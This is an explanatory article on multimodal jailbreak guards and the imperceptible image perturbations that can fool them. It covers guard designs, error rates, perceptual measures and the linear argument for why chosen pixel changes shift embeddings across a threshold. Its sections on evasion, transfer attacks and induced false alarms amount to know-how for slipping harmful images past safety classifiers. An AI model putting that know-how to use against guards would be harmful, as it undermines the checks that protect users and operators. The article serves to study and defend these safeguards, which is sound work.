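# Multimodal jailbreak guards and image perturbations that people cannot see

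## What a multimodal guard is and what it has to decide

A multimodal jailbreak guard is a model that screens the images and text people send to an AI system, the system's answers, or both. "Multimodal" means that the system accepts more than one kind of input, here images and text. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Companies use guards to catch both jailbreaks and harmful requests that involve no trickery.

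Each of these systems uses a neural network to turn a picture's pixels into a list of numbers, and everything later depends on that list. A perturbation, a deliberate change to the pixel values, can alter the list a good deal while the picture looks the same to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described what researchers now call adversarial examples. It reported that a "hardly perceptible" change, found by maximising the network's prediction error, made an image classifier mislabel a picture. The same change also fooled a second network trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

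### One request, from upload to answer

When a user uploads a photo of a cluttered table and types "how do I buy this?", the photo and the question go first to an input guard, which returns a verdict and often a category of harm. The software around the model then acts on the verdict. *SHIELD* (2025), a research design for this step, assigns each category an instruction to block the request, reframe it towards safe educational material, or forward it. When several instructions apply, the software follows the most restrictive one. Some classifiers don't block anything themselves. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, describes one whose risk scores help human reviewers choose which images to examine first.

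If the request goes through, a network in the answering model called the vision encoder turns the photo into numbers. The language model uses those numbers and the words of the question to write its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. An output guard then checks the answer. Many services show the answer while the model is still writing it, so a check at the end comes too late for anything the user has already read.

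*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024), Meta's report on a guard for conversations about images, recommends checking both the user's input and the model's answer. It gives the example of a question about "this" in an image of a table. If the table holds a lamp and a handgun, nobody can tell from the input alone which of them "this" means, but the answer usually makes it clear.

The answering model may also refuse a request on its own because its developers trained it to, and that training stays in effect even if every guard is switched off. Chi and colleagues call this kind of training a model-level safeguard and a guard a system-level safeguard. The model may still refuse a request after the guard has let the image through, so testers learn little about the guard from a test of the whole system unless they record which part stopped each request.

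### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Researchers call the vision encoder's list of numbers an embedding. Training is supposed to place inputs with similar meanings close together, and some encoders put pictures and sentences into the same space, so that a photo of a dog lands near the words "a dog". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the phrase "a handgun" has the embedding **b** = (1, 2, 2), a photo of a handgun has **a** = (2, 1, 2), and a photo of a beach has **c** = (2, −2, −1).

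The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when one draws them as arrows from the same point:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, which are both 3 here. The result is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.89, for the handgun photo and the phrase, and (2 − 4 − 2) / 9, or about −0.44, for the beach photo and the phrase. A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change the result, because the arrow still points in the same direction.

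A crude guard could flag any photo whose cosine similarity to "a handgun" exceeds 0.8. If a perturbation moved the handgun photo's embedding from (2, 1, 2) to (2, 0, 1), the similarity would fall to about 0.60 and the photo would pass.

### Four ways to build a guard

The crude guard belongs to the first design, which puts a threshold or a small classifier on top of an image embedding or a joint image-text embedding. A trained classifier replaces the single comparison with learned weights and can cover many categories at once. Guards of this type add little computation, since the embedding, which takes the most compute, may have been computed anyway. The Visual Guard Module from the research institute ETRI is similar. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes it as a lightweight classifier inside a vision-language model that sorts images into 20 safety categories while the main model answers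 the user's question.

The second design is a generative guard, a whole vision-language model fine-tuned to write a verdict. Llama Guard 3 Vision starts from Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters. Its encoder rescales each image into four chunks of 560 × 560 pixels. The accompanying text contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories, from a list of 13. During training, Chi and colleagues shuffled the category numbers and randomly left out categories that an example did not violate, so that the model would follow the list in the prompt and not a memorised one. The guard takes one image at a time and works best in English.

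Llama Guard 4, its successor, has 12 billion parameters and an "early fusion" architecture, in which one network processes pieces of the image and text together. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it cuts an image into tiles of 336 × 336 pixels and adds a smaller copy of the whole image. It judges image and text jointly, and Meta did not design it to classify an image alone. The developer must leave out the assistant's answer when checking the user's input, but must include both the input and the answer when checking the answer. Llama Guard 4 has the same vision encoder as the Llama 4 models it usually protects, so an image that confuses the encoder may cause errors in both the guard and the model. Meta tells developers to give the guard images in the same resolution and aspect ratio as they give the answering model. Otherwise the two could process different pixels.

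A guard that writes words can look like a different sort of thing from a threshold on a number, but underneath it has a number too. Shieldstral, a guard from the French company Mistral, makes this explicit. The operator writes a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the model computes one raw score for the word "yes" and one for "no". *Shieldstral* (2026) gives the rule that combines them:

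s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The guard flags the content when s is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when "yes" has at least as high a raw score as "no". For example, s is about 0.73 when "yes" leads by 1 and about 0.27 when it trails by 1. Since s varies continuously with the pixel values, someone who can measure s can look for pixel changes that move it across 0.5.

The third design, a perturbation detector, looks for signs that someone has tampered with an image, whatever the image depicts. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a toolbox for testing attacks and defences, includes two methods of this general type. JailGuard makes altered copies of an input and checks whether the results diverge. CIDER measures shifts in the similarity between image and text.

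The fourth design monitors the answering model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to each token, instead of processing the image a second time. As Jia and colleagues describe it, HiddenDetect calculates the cosine similarity between those states and a fixed direction associated with refusal. The monitor in *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, copies the hidden states from selected layers, combines them using learned weights, and gives every token position a probability for each category of risk. It raises a flag when any probability reaches that category's threshold. The answering model stays frozen. In Alibaba's tests, the monitor added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time of a 122-billion-parameter model, probably far less than a separate guard model would add. Because it scores each token, it can also interrupt an answer partway through.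 But its only information about the image comes from the answering model's hidden states, so a perturbation that distorts those states also distorts the monitor's input.

### Harmful content and tampered pixels

The embedding classifier, the generative guard and the hidden-state monitor normally check whether content is harmful, while the perturbation detector checks whether someone has tampered with the image.

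Whether an image has been perturbed and whether a request is harmful are separate questions. Suppose an illustrator posts a harmless picture of a teapot after adding faint noise to make it less useful as training data for image generators. Another user uploads an unaltered phone photo of the bottles under the sink and asks how to make a poison gas from them. A perfect perturbation detector would block the teapot picture and allow the harmful request, which is the opposite of what a perfect content guard would do.

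Neither question has a clear-cut answer. Phones and websites compress and resize pictures all the time, so a detector has to distinguish tampering from these routine changes. What counts as harmful depends on who is running the service. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. *SafeAtlas-VL*, a dataset with accompanying guard models, grades the image, the request and the response separately on a five-level scale instead of giving a yes/no verdict.

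The two questions are linked because tampering can change a content guard's verdict while the correct verdict stays the same. Evasion occurs when a perturbation makes the guard pass harmful content, and an induced false alarm occurs when it makes the guard block harmless content. An attacker could use false alarms to get a rival's product photos rejected or to make a moderation team stop trusting its own alerts, so Chi and colleagues seem to have been too quick to doubt, in a footnote, that this was a useful goal. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies induced false alarms in four multimodal guards, including Llama Guard 3 Vision.

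### Error rates and the attacker's access

Guards also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that a guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. On Meta's internal test set, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 62.3% of harmful prompts and 5.2% of harmless ones. It did better on answers, flagging 91.6% of harmful ones and 1.6% of harmless ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that Chi and colleagues prompted to do the same job, flagged 84.3% of harmful prompts but also 48.5% of harmless ones. Part of that false positive rate comes from the scoring, since they counted an item as flagged "unsafe" whenever GPT-4o declined to classify it.

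When harmful requests are rare, even a false positive rate of 5.2% can make most alarms false. Suppose that 100 prompts in 10,000 are harmful. At Meta's measured rates, the guard would catch about 62 of them and miss 38, but it would also flag about 515 of the 9,900 harmless prompts, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false. Many reports give only F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test set, so F1 does too, and it can overstate how well a guard will perform when most users are innocent.

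False positive rates also depend on the kind of harmless material. NVIDIA's guard Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety wrongly flagged 3.0% of inputs across three collections of benign documents, diagrams and exam questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these errors involved document images, which can resemble private records. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guards, testers replaced everything harmful with meaningless filler. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model used as a guard, still flagged 87% of the inputs on average, so it was responding to something other than harm. Other guards in the same test, including OmniGuard and GuardReasoner, had false positive rates near zero.

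How easily an attacker can make a guard err depends on their access to it. With white-box access, the attacker has the guard's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how much a slight change to each pixel would change the guard's score. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Chi and colleagues assumed white-box access, because anyone can download Llama Guard 3 Vision, and found the guard much easier to fool when it was classifying prompts than when it was classifying answers. Commercial services are mostly black boxes, but an attacker can compute a perturbation on a downloadable model and try it on a closed one. If it fools the closed model too, the attack is said to transfer, as in the early experiment by Szegedy and colleagues with a second network.

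### Which guards are current in late 2026

Researchers have moved on from the two Llama Guards, though they still use both as reference points. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark from August, tests a fairly representative set of current guards: Nemotron 3.5, Shieldstral, SingGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni. The versions tested are small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Nemotron 3.5 takes a prompt, one image and an answer together, in 12 languages, and returns a label with optional categories and reasoning. GuardReasoner-Omni also handles video and audio. OpenAI's open-weight guard handles only text, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025).

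The clearest change since Llama Guard 3 Vision is that operators can write much more of the policy at run time. Shieldstral takes the policy as a question, and Nemotron 3.5 takes it as free text. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that applies whichever rules are active. The guard has a fast mode, a slow mode that works through the rules one by one, and a hybrid mode that stops early when its first verdict has high confidence.

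It is hard to say which guard is best, because developers mostly publish their own comparisons. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports that Shieldstral reached an F1 of 83.8% on Mistral's image and image-text benchmarks, against 77.6% for OmniGuard. On Alibaba's multimodal prompts, PGuard scored 74.1%, HiddenDetect 63.8% and Llama Guard 4 only 47.4%. The test sets differ, so scores from one comparison can't be measured directly against scores from the other. An F1 score on a fixed collection of inputs also doesn't measure how well a guard would handle images whose pixels were chosen to fool it.

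## What "imperceptible" means and how it is measured

Before testing a guard on deliberately altered images, researchers must decide how much alteration to allow. They usually want changes that a person wouldn't notice, but they can't ask people to check every image, because a program may try dozens of versions of one picture while searching for a perturbation. So most papers set a numerical limit on the pixel changes and call anything within it imperceptible. Whether people can see such a change depends on the picture, the screen and how closely they look.

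### Norms and budgets

A digital photo stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and each is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. Write x for the original list of numbers and x + δ for the altered one, so that δ is the perturbation. A norm boils δ down to a single size. Papers mostly use these two:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

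The L-infinity norm (L∞) is the largest change to any one colour value. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, so it grows with both the number of values that change and the size of each change. For the changes (8, −8, 8, 0), L∞ is 8 and L2 is √192, or about 13.9. For (0, 0, 14, 0), both are 14. A limit of 8 on L∞ would allow the first set and forbid the second, although their L2 norms are almost the same. Some papers also use L0, which counts how many pixels changed.

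The budget, ε, is the largest change a test allows to any colour value. Papers usually rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, about 3% of the full range. In the best-known adversarial example, a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon after changes of less than one step. An ordinary 8-bit image file can't store changes that small, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

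L2 budgets are harder to compare because they depend on image size. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7 in a 32 × 32 pixel thumbnail, but about 30 in one of the 560 × 560 pixel chunks that Llama Guard 3 Vision processes.

Researchers use norms more for convenience than for how well they match human eyesight. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, an overview of the field, calls them convenient to implement and to study mathematically. A program can keep a perturbation within an L∞ budget by trimming any change larger than ε back to ε. Laboratories that use the same budget on the same images can compare results, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a decision. But Goodfellow also gives an example with handwritten digits in which an image of a different digit is closer to the original than a noisy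 copy of the same digit is, whether measured by L0, L2 or L1 (the total size of all the changes). L∞ works better in that example because noise makes small changes everywhere, while turning one digit into another takes large changes in a few places.

### Eight steps on a grey patch

The light from a screen is not proportional to the stored number. On a display with a gamma of 2.2, a common setting, luminance (roughly, how much light a patch sends towards the viewer) is proportional to the stored number raised to the power 2.2. If a flat mid-grey patch goes from 128 to 136, its luminance rises by a factor of

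(136 / 128)^2.2 = 1.0625^2.2 ≈ 1.14

or about 14%.

For comparison, *GreedyFool* (2020) gives a formula for the smallest visible change, T, in steps of the 0–255 scale:

T = 17 × (1 − √(I / 127)) + 3, if I is at most 127

T = 3 × (I − 127) / 128 + 3, if I is above 127

Here I is the brightest value in a small window around the pixel. The threshold is 20 steps against black, 6 against white and 3 against mid-grey. Three steps up from 128 is about 5% more luminance. A difference of eight steps is well over twice the mid-grey threshold, so most people would see the edge if the left half of a grey square were at 128 and the right half at 136.

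According to the formula, a change of eight steps is invisible only against backgrounds with pixel values below about 63. Yet Elsayed and colleagues noticed in their own altered photos that small changes can look larger in dark regions. Raising a pixel value from 20 to 28 more than doubles the luminance, and their volunteers sat in a dimly lit room. On a phone in daylight, reflections would probably hide such a difference. A visibility threshold applies only to particular viewing conditions, which papers that rely on a norm seldom state.

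Adversarial perturbations also tend to look like fine noise, brightening one pixel and darkening the next, rather than brightening a whole patch. When the pixels are small enough, the eye blurs neighbours together, so the changes partly cancel. Suppose every pixel moves by +8 or −8 at random and the eye in effect averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. A block's average then typically changes by 8/√16, or 2 steps, which is below the threshold even on mid-grey.

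Detail already in a picture, such as texture, makes added detail harder to see, an effect called masking. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) describes models that combine masking with sensitivity to luminance to estimate how much each part of a picture can change before people notice. Such a model would allow much larger changes in grass or gravel than in a clear sky. Engineers first developed these models for image compression, to discard data that viewers would not miss.

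### Where the norm and the eye disagree

An L∞ budget doesn't reflect any of this. The same noise has the same norm on sky and on grass, though it may be obvious on the sky and invisible on the grass.

Conversely, people would hardly notice if a picture were shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift is a large perturbation by any of these norms, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In a photo of black railings against a white wall, the pixels along each edge would change by 255 levels, about 32 times the usual budget. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two thumbnails, of a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and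 the largest change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

Visibility also depends on where the changes are. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) describes an early, informal attempt to find when perturbations become visible. Noise spread evenly over the image became visible at about 15 steps. With another method, which concentrated its changes around the object, the largest change had to reach about 100. The researchers judged this by eye themselves, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on a single L∞ threshold.

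Zooming in can make a perturbation visible without changing it. At four times the width and height, each noisy pixel covers a 4 × 4 square on the screen, and noise that was too fine to see can become a coarse pattern. Viewing time also matters, because the eye has high resolution only in roughly the central five degrees of its view. Someone who glances at a picture may miss fine noise near the edges. Someone comparing the original and the altered copy side by side can look for differences, and Gilmer and colleagues observe that the result then depends on how much time that person has and whether they are motivated to find any.

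### Measuring what people notice

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change that observers detect at a stated rate under stated viewing conditions. It's hard to measure by asking "can you see any noise?", because a cautious person and an eager one may see the same thing and answer differently. In a forced-choice experiment, the viewer sees two pictures and must pick the altered one. A viewer who sees no difference will be right half the time.

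Suppose a viewer really sees the change in a share d of the trials and guesses in the rest. The share of correct answers is then

p = d + (1 − d)/2

so d = 2p − 1. A score of 75% means that the viewer saw the change about half the time, and researchers often use that score as the threshold. A score of 60% sounds respectable but corresponds to seeing the change in only one trial in five.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) used a variant of this design with 50 people recruited online. Participants saw two images in sequence and had up to ten seconds to say whether they were completely identical. The experimenters balanced the trials so that guessing would give 50% accuracy, and used the false detections to correct for people who tended to answer "different". Every tenth trial showed two obviously different pictures to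 check attention.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a just-noticeable-difference experiment on L∞ and L2 perturbations, slight warping, recolouring, and distortions based on JPEG compression, each at three strengths. It plots how often each kind of attack fooled a classifier against how often people answered correctly about the pictures. This compares the attacks more fairly than giving them all the same norm, because a norm barely applies to warping.

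Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people correctly identified perturbed images. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations but spotted those at ε = 4.8 (presumably 4.8/255) at a "semi-consistent rate", so people who are looking for a perturbation at the usual budget of 8/255 will probably find it fairly often.

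Sharif and colleagues instead tested whether people still recognise what an altered picture shows. They recruited 399 people in the United States, showed each 25 small images at three sizes, and had them choose one of ten labels for each image. One group saw the originals. A second saw versions altered to fool a neural network while staying as close as possible to the originals, and a third saw versions whose changes had a similar norm but were designed to mislead people too. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

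| Norm and size of change | Originals | Altered to fool a network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, between 4% and 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The top row has the most dramatic result, but it is also the easiest to explain, because the images were handwritten digits that a member of the team edited by hand in a photo editor. A few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. The other two rows used thumbnails of animals and vehicles and much larger budgets than are common now. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about 25/255, more than three times 8/255, and an L2 norm of 6 is more than three times what a perturbation of 8/255 could reach on a picture of that size. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. They established that a change within a norm limit can alter what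 an image means to people. Whether people can see a typical attack is a separate question, since someone can see noise all over a picture of a horse and still call it a horse.

### SSIM and LPIPS

Researchers have tried to replace norms with measures closer to human judgement. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of two pictures. For a window x in one and the matching window y in the other,

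SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is the variance (how much the brightness varies), σₓᵧ is the covariance (how far the two windows vary together), and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the bottom line away from zero. Averaging over all windows gives a score of at most 1, which identical pictures reach. A fixed amount of noise lowers the score more in a smooth window than in a busy one, because the original variance in the smooth window is small. That is an improvement on L∞.

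But SSIM still compares pixels at matching positions, so it handles shifts and rotations poorly. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 between the horse thumbnail and its slightly shifted or rotated copy. They also replaced the face in a photo of one actor with another actor's and got 0.95, while adding noise to the original photo gave 0.87, so the face swap counted as the smaller change.

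LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) uses a neural network. It runs both pictures through an image classifier, takes the intermediate numbers at several layers, and adds up the weighted differences:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(x)ₚ − φₗ(x′)ₚ)‖₂²

Here φₗ(x)ₚ is the list of numbers at layer l and position p, rescaled to a standard length, Nₗ is the number of positions, wₗ is a list of weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Identical pictures score 0. Researchers fit the weights to people's judgements about which of two distorted pictures looks closer to an original. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* compared LPIPS with answers from its own visibility study and found that the version built on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, matched those answers best.

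LPIPS depends on a neural network, which small pixel changes can mislead. A picture could therefore have a high LPIPS distance from the original and look the same, and someone who optimised a perturbation against LPIPS might produce a picture that has a low distance but looks different. Because LPIPS averages over the whole image, a picture with one obvious blotch in the sky can also score low. Sharif and colleagues recommend studies with human viewers alongside any such measure, which still seems right.

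### Do look-alike images need the same verdict?

Much of the concern about perturbations depends on an argument that papers rarely spell out. For two images sent with the same text under the same policy, it goes like this:

1. A content guard should judge an image by what it depicts.
2. If people can't tell two images apart, the images depict the same thing.
3. So the same verdict is correct for both.
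4. The guard passes one and blocks the other.
5. So at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

This conclusion does not show which verdict is wrong, because a perturbation could correct a mistake that the guard made on the original image.

Borderline cases cause a problem for step 3. A series of a thousand pictures could turn a toy pistol into a real one so gradually that nobody could tell any picture from the next. A guard that passes the toy and blocks the real pistol must change its verdict somewhere in the series, however good it is. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. The argument should therefore apply only to images that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless under the policy, and either verdict should be acceptable for those in between.

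The first premise also has an exception. Some perturbations target the answering model rather than the guard and can change that model's output. A guard that blocks such an image but passes the original therefore hasn't made an error, even if the two look identical. But detecting such perturbations is a job for a perturbation detector.

Experiments on human vision bear mainly on the second premise. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photos for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns to cut off further processing, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The team had computed perturbations against ten neural networks, with ε at 32 steps. People made more mistakes on these photos than on photos with the same perturbation flipped upside down, so noise alone didn't explain the extra mistakes. When neither label was correct, people leaned towards the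 one the perturbation was meant to suggest. However, the researchers had chosen a large ε to improve their chances of influencing people. The changes were big enough to notice, and viewers with unlimited time generally weren't fooled.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used budgets from 2 to 16 steps. About 100 volunteers per condition saw two altered copies of the same photo and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photo showed an omelette. With a budget of 2 steps, people chose the copy that the perturbation had pushed towards the named class in 52% of trials, where chance would give 50%. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose that copy in 85.3%. The effect on people was tiny but statistically reliable, and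 it grew with the budget. When asked to name the object in a single picture, people made relatively few mistakes even at 16 steps.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined adversarial images, including some cruder ones, and found that this kind of agreement between people and networks was weak, varied a lot between people and pictures, and fell to near chance when the experimenters controlled the choice of images and the answers on offer. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler images and tighter controls, so their small effect is probably real. It still doesn't weaken the argument about guards much, because the effect doesn't change what an image depicts. People forced to choose which of two omelette pictures looks more like a cat may lean slightly towards one, but both still show omelettes. Similarly, a photo of a handgun that seems very slightly more like a hairdryer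 still shows a handgun.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found that perturbations of up to 8/255 can change what people see in small images. The team trained a network to resist such perturbations on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 thumbnails, and it classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under a strong set of attacks. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled it. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, more than a quarter of the network's apparent failures. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the network, because the picture now seemed to show something else. Excluding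 the invalid images raised the network's score to 79.49%.

This evidence is limited, since there were only three raters, all from the research team, and the thumbnails are tiny. But a network's resistance to perturbations may make such cases more likely. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small perturbations computed on networks with this sort of training could strongly change the category people saw, while those computed on ordinary networks could not. Plausibly, this is because meaningless noise no longer changes a resistant network's output, so the search has to alter features that people also use. If the same holds for guards, testers will need to inspect the perturbed images more carefully as guards become more resistant.

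Keeping within a budget of 8/255 therefore doesn't guarantee that people can't tell the altered image from the original. This doesn't refute the argument, which only concerns images that people can't tell apart. But when a paper reports that a guard changed its verdict within such a budget, the reader needs to know whether anyone looked at the images. For photo-sized images and ordinary networks, I expect most altered images to keep their meaning, but the Bartoldson result is a good reason to check.

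### When an attacker needs invisibility

Attackers don't have to follow the rules of a benchmark. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with undetectable changes, and reported in 2018 that they had found no compelling example. Often an attacker would benefit from subtlety but could manage without it. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past the software that recognises copyrighted video, but the viewers are on the streamer's side and will put up with odd cropping or a large border as long as they can watch the fight.

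The same goes for a user who uploads a picture to a chatbot and hopes that an automated guard will pass it. If no person looks at the upload, visible noise doesn't matter to the user. The picture only has to keep what the answering model needs to respond usefully. Even if a company employs human reviewers, a perturbation may keep them from seeing the picture. For instance, if the perturbation lowered the risk score from OpenAI's child-safety classifier, the picture could wait a long time before anyone saw it.

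A reviewer who opens the picture constrains the attacker, but less than the word "imperceptible" implies, because the reviewer normally has no original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues call the requirement in such cases a "non-suspicious input", meaning that the picture has to look like something a person might ordinarily send. Many ordinary pictures are grainy, badly compressed or slightly crooked. Matching the original closely matters more when the original is easy to find, as with a famous news photo.

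Attacks that induce false alarms probably give the best reason to require invisible perturbations. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes an attacker who posts altered but harmless pictures online, which unsuspecting users download and include in their own requests. The paper uses a small L∞ budget to keep the perturbations imperceptible, so that users keep sharing the pictures without noticing the tampering. People do avoid sharing pictures that look damaged, but they would usually see only the altered copy, and a little grain in a landscape might not put them off.

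Testing a guard with small budgets is useful even when attackers don't care about visibility. Every perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255, so a guard that fails at the smaller budget is also vulnerable to attackers with a larger one. The guard may still fail on images that are cropped, rotated or covered in visible noise, even if it withstands tiny changes.

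## Why an embedding can change when the picture looks the same

Changing one colour value by eight steps has almost no effect on a vision encoder's output. But a picture contains many colour values, and someone who can choose whether to raise or lower each one can make the tiny effects add up. This can happen even in a simple weighted sum.

### A linear score on 150,528 numbers

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for vision encoders, consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose a guard multiplies each value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold:

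s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with n = 150,528

Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by

s(x + δ) − s(x) = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

The budget ε = 8/255 is about 0.0314 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each term can add at most 0.0314 × |wᵢ|. It adds exactly that much when δᵢ is as large as the budget allows and has the same sign as its weight. The largest possible shift is therefore

0.0314 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

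Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. (Values already close to 0 or 255 have less room to move, which makes the real maximum slightly smaller.)

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by eight steps. The average shift is zero, because the ups and downs tend to cancel. The variances of independent changes add, so the typical shift, measured by the standard deviation, is

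0.0314 × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

To compare the two, suppose that the weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average of |wᵢ| is then σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, and the average of wᵢ² is σ². Dividing the worst-case shift by the typical random one gives

nσ√(2/π) / (σ√n) = √(2n/π) ≈ 310

With σ = 0.001, the worst-case shift is about 3.8 and the typical random shift is about 0.012. If a harmful photo scored 1 above the threshold, a chosen perturbation of slightly over two steps per value would bring it below the threshold. Random noise of eight steps would need a fluctuation of 82 standard deviations to do the same, which will never happen. The ratio of the worst-case shift to the typical random shift grows with the square root of the number of values, from about 44 for a 32 × 32 thumbnail to about 774 for a 560 × 560 chunk.

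*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this argument and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by a quarter of the full range, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People could easily see the change but could still read the digits.

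The ratio of 310 doesn't depend on how large the weights are, so it can't show whether a particular image is at risk. If σ were 0.0001, the ratio would still be 310, but the worst-case shift would be only 0.38 and the photo in the example would stay blocked. The ratio does depend on how the weights vary. It would be 388 if they all had the same magnitude and 1 if only one were nonzero. If all the weights were positive, the worst-case perturbation would brighten the whole picture, which people might well notice. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that even an invisible change causes an error only if it moves the image across the classifier's boundary without also moving it across the correct one.

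Encoders aren't linear, but for a small enough perturbation a linear formula approximates them:

E(x + δ) ≈ E(x) + Jδ

E(x) is the embedding, and J is a table of slopes with one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each colour value. Each row works like the list of weights above, except that the slopes change from one image to the next. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses this approximation for random noise in CLIP, OpenAI's widely used encoder for images and text. The approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows. CLIP also reacts to plain added noise, according to *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), so the gap between chosen and random changes in a real encoder could be quite different from 310.

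### Three degrees across a threshold

In the three-number example, the cosine similarity between the handgun photo and the phrase "a handgun" was about 0.89. With encoders like CLIP, even a well-matched photo and caption usually have a much lower cosine, and the cosines of good and bad matches fall within a narrow band. Suppose, for illustration, that a handgun photo has a cosine of 0.30 with the phrase and that the guard flags images above 0.27. A perturbation that lowers the cosine to 0.25 would let the photo pass.

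A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of 72.5 degrees and a cosine of 0.25 to 75.5 degrees, so the embedding has turned by only 3 degrees. If the embedding has length 1, its endpoint has moved by about 0.05. A turn of less than 2 degrees is enough to cross the threshold. Starting from a perfect match, the same 0.05 drop in cosine would take a turn of 18 degrees, because the cosine changes slowly when two vectors are nearly parallel and fastest when they are at right angles.

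The direction of the turn also matters. In an embedding of 768 numbers, a 3-degree turn in a random direction would typically change the cosine by only about 0.002. The same turn lowers the cosine by 0.05 only if it is directly away from the phrase, and random noise is very unlikely to turn the embedding that way.

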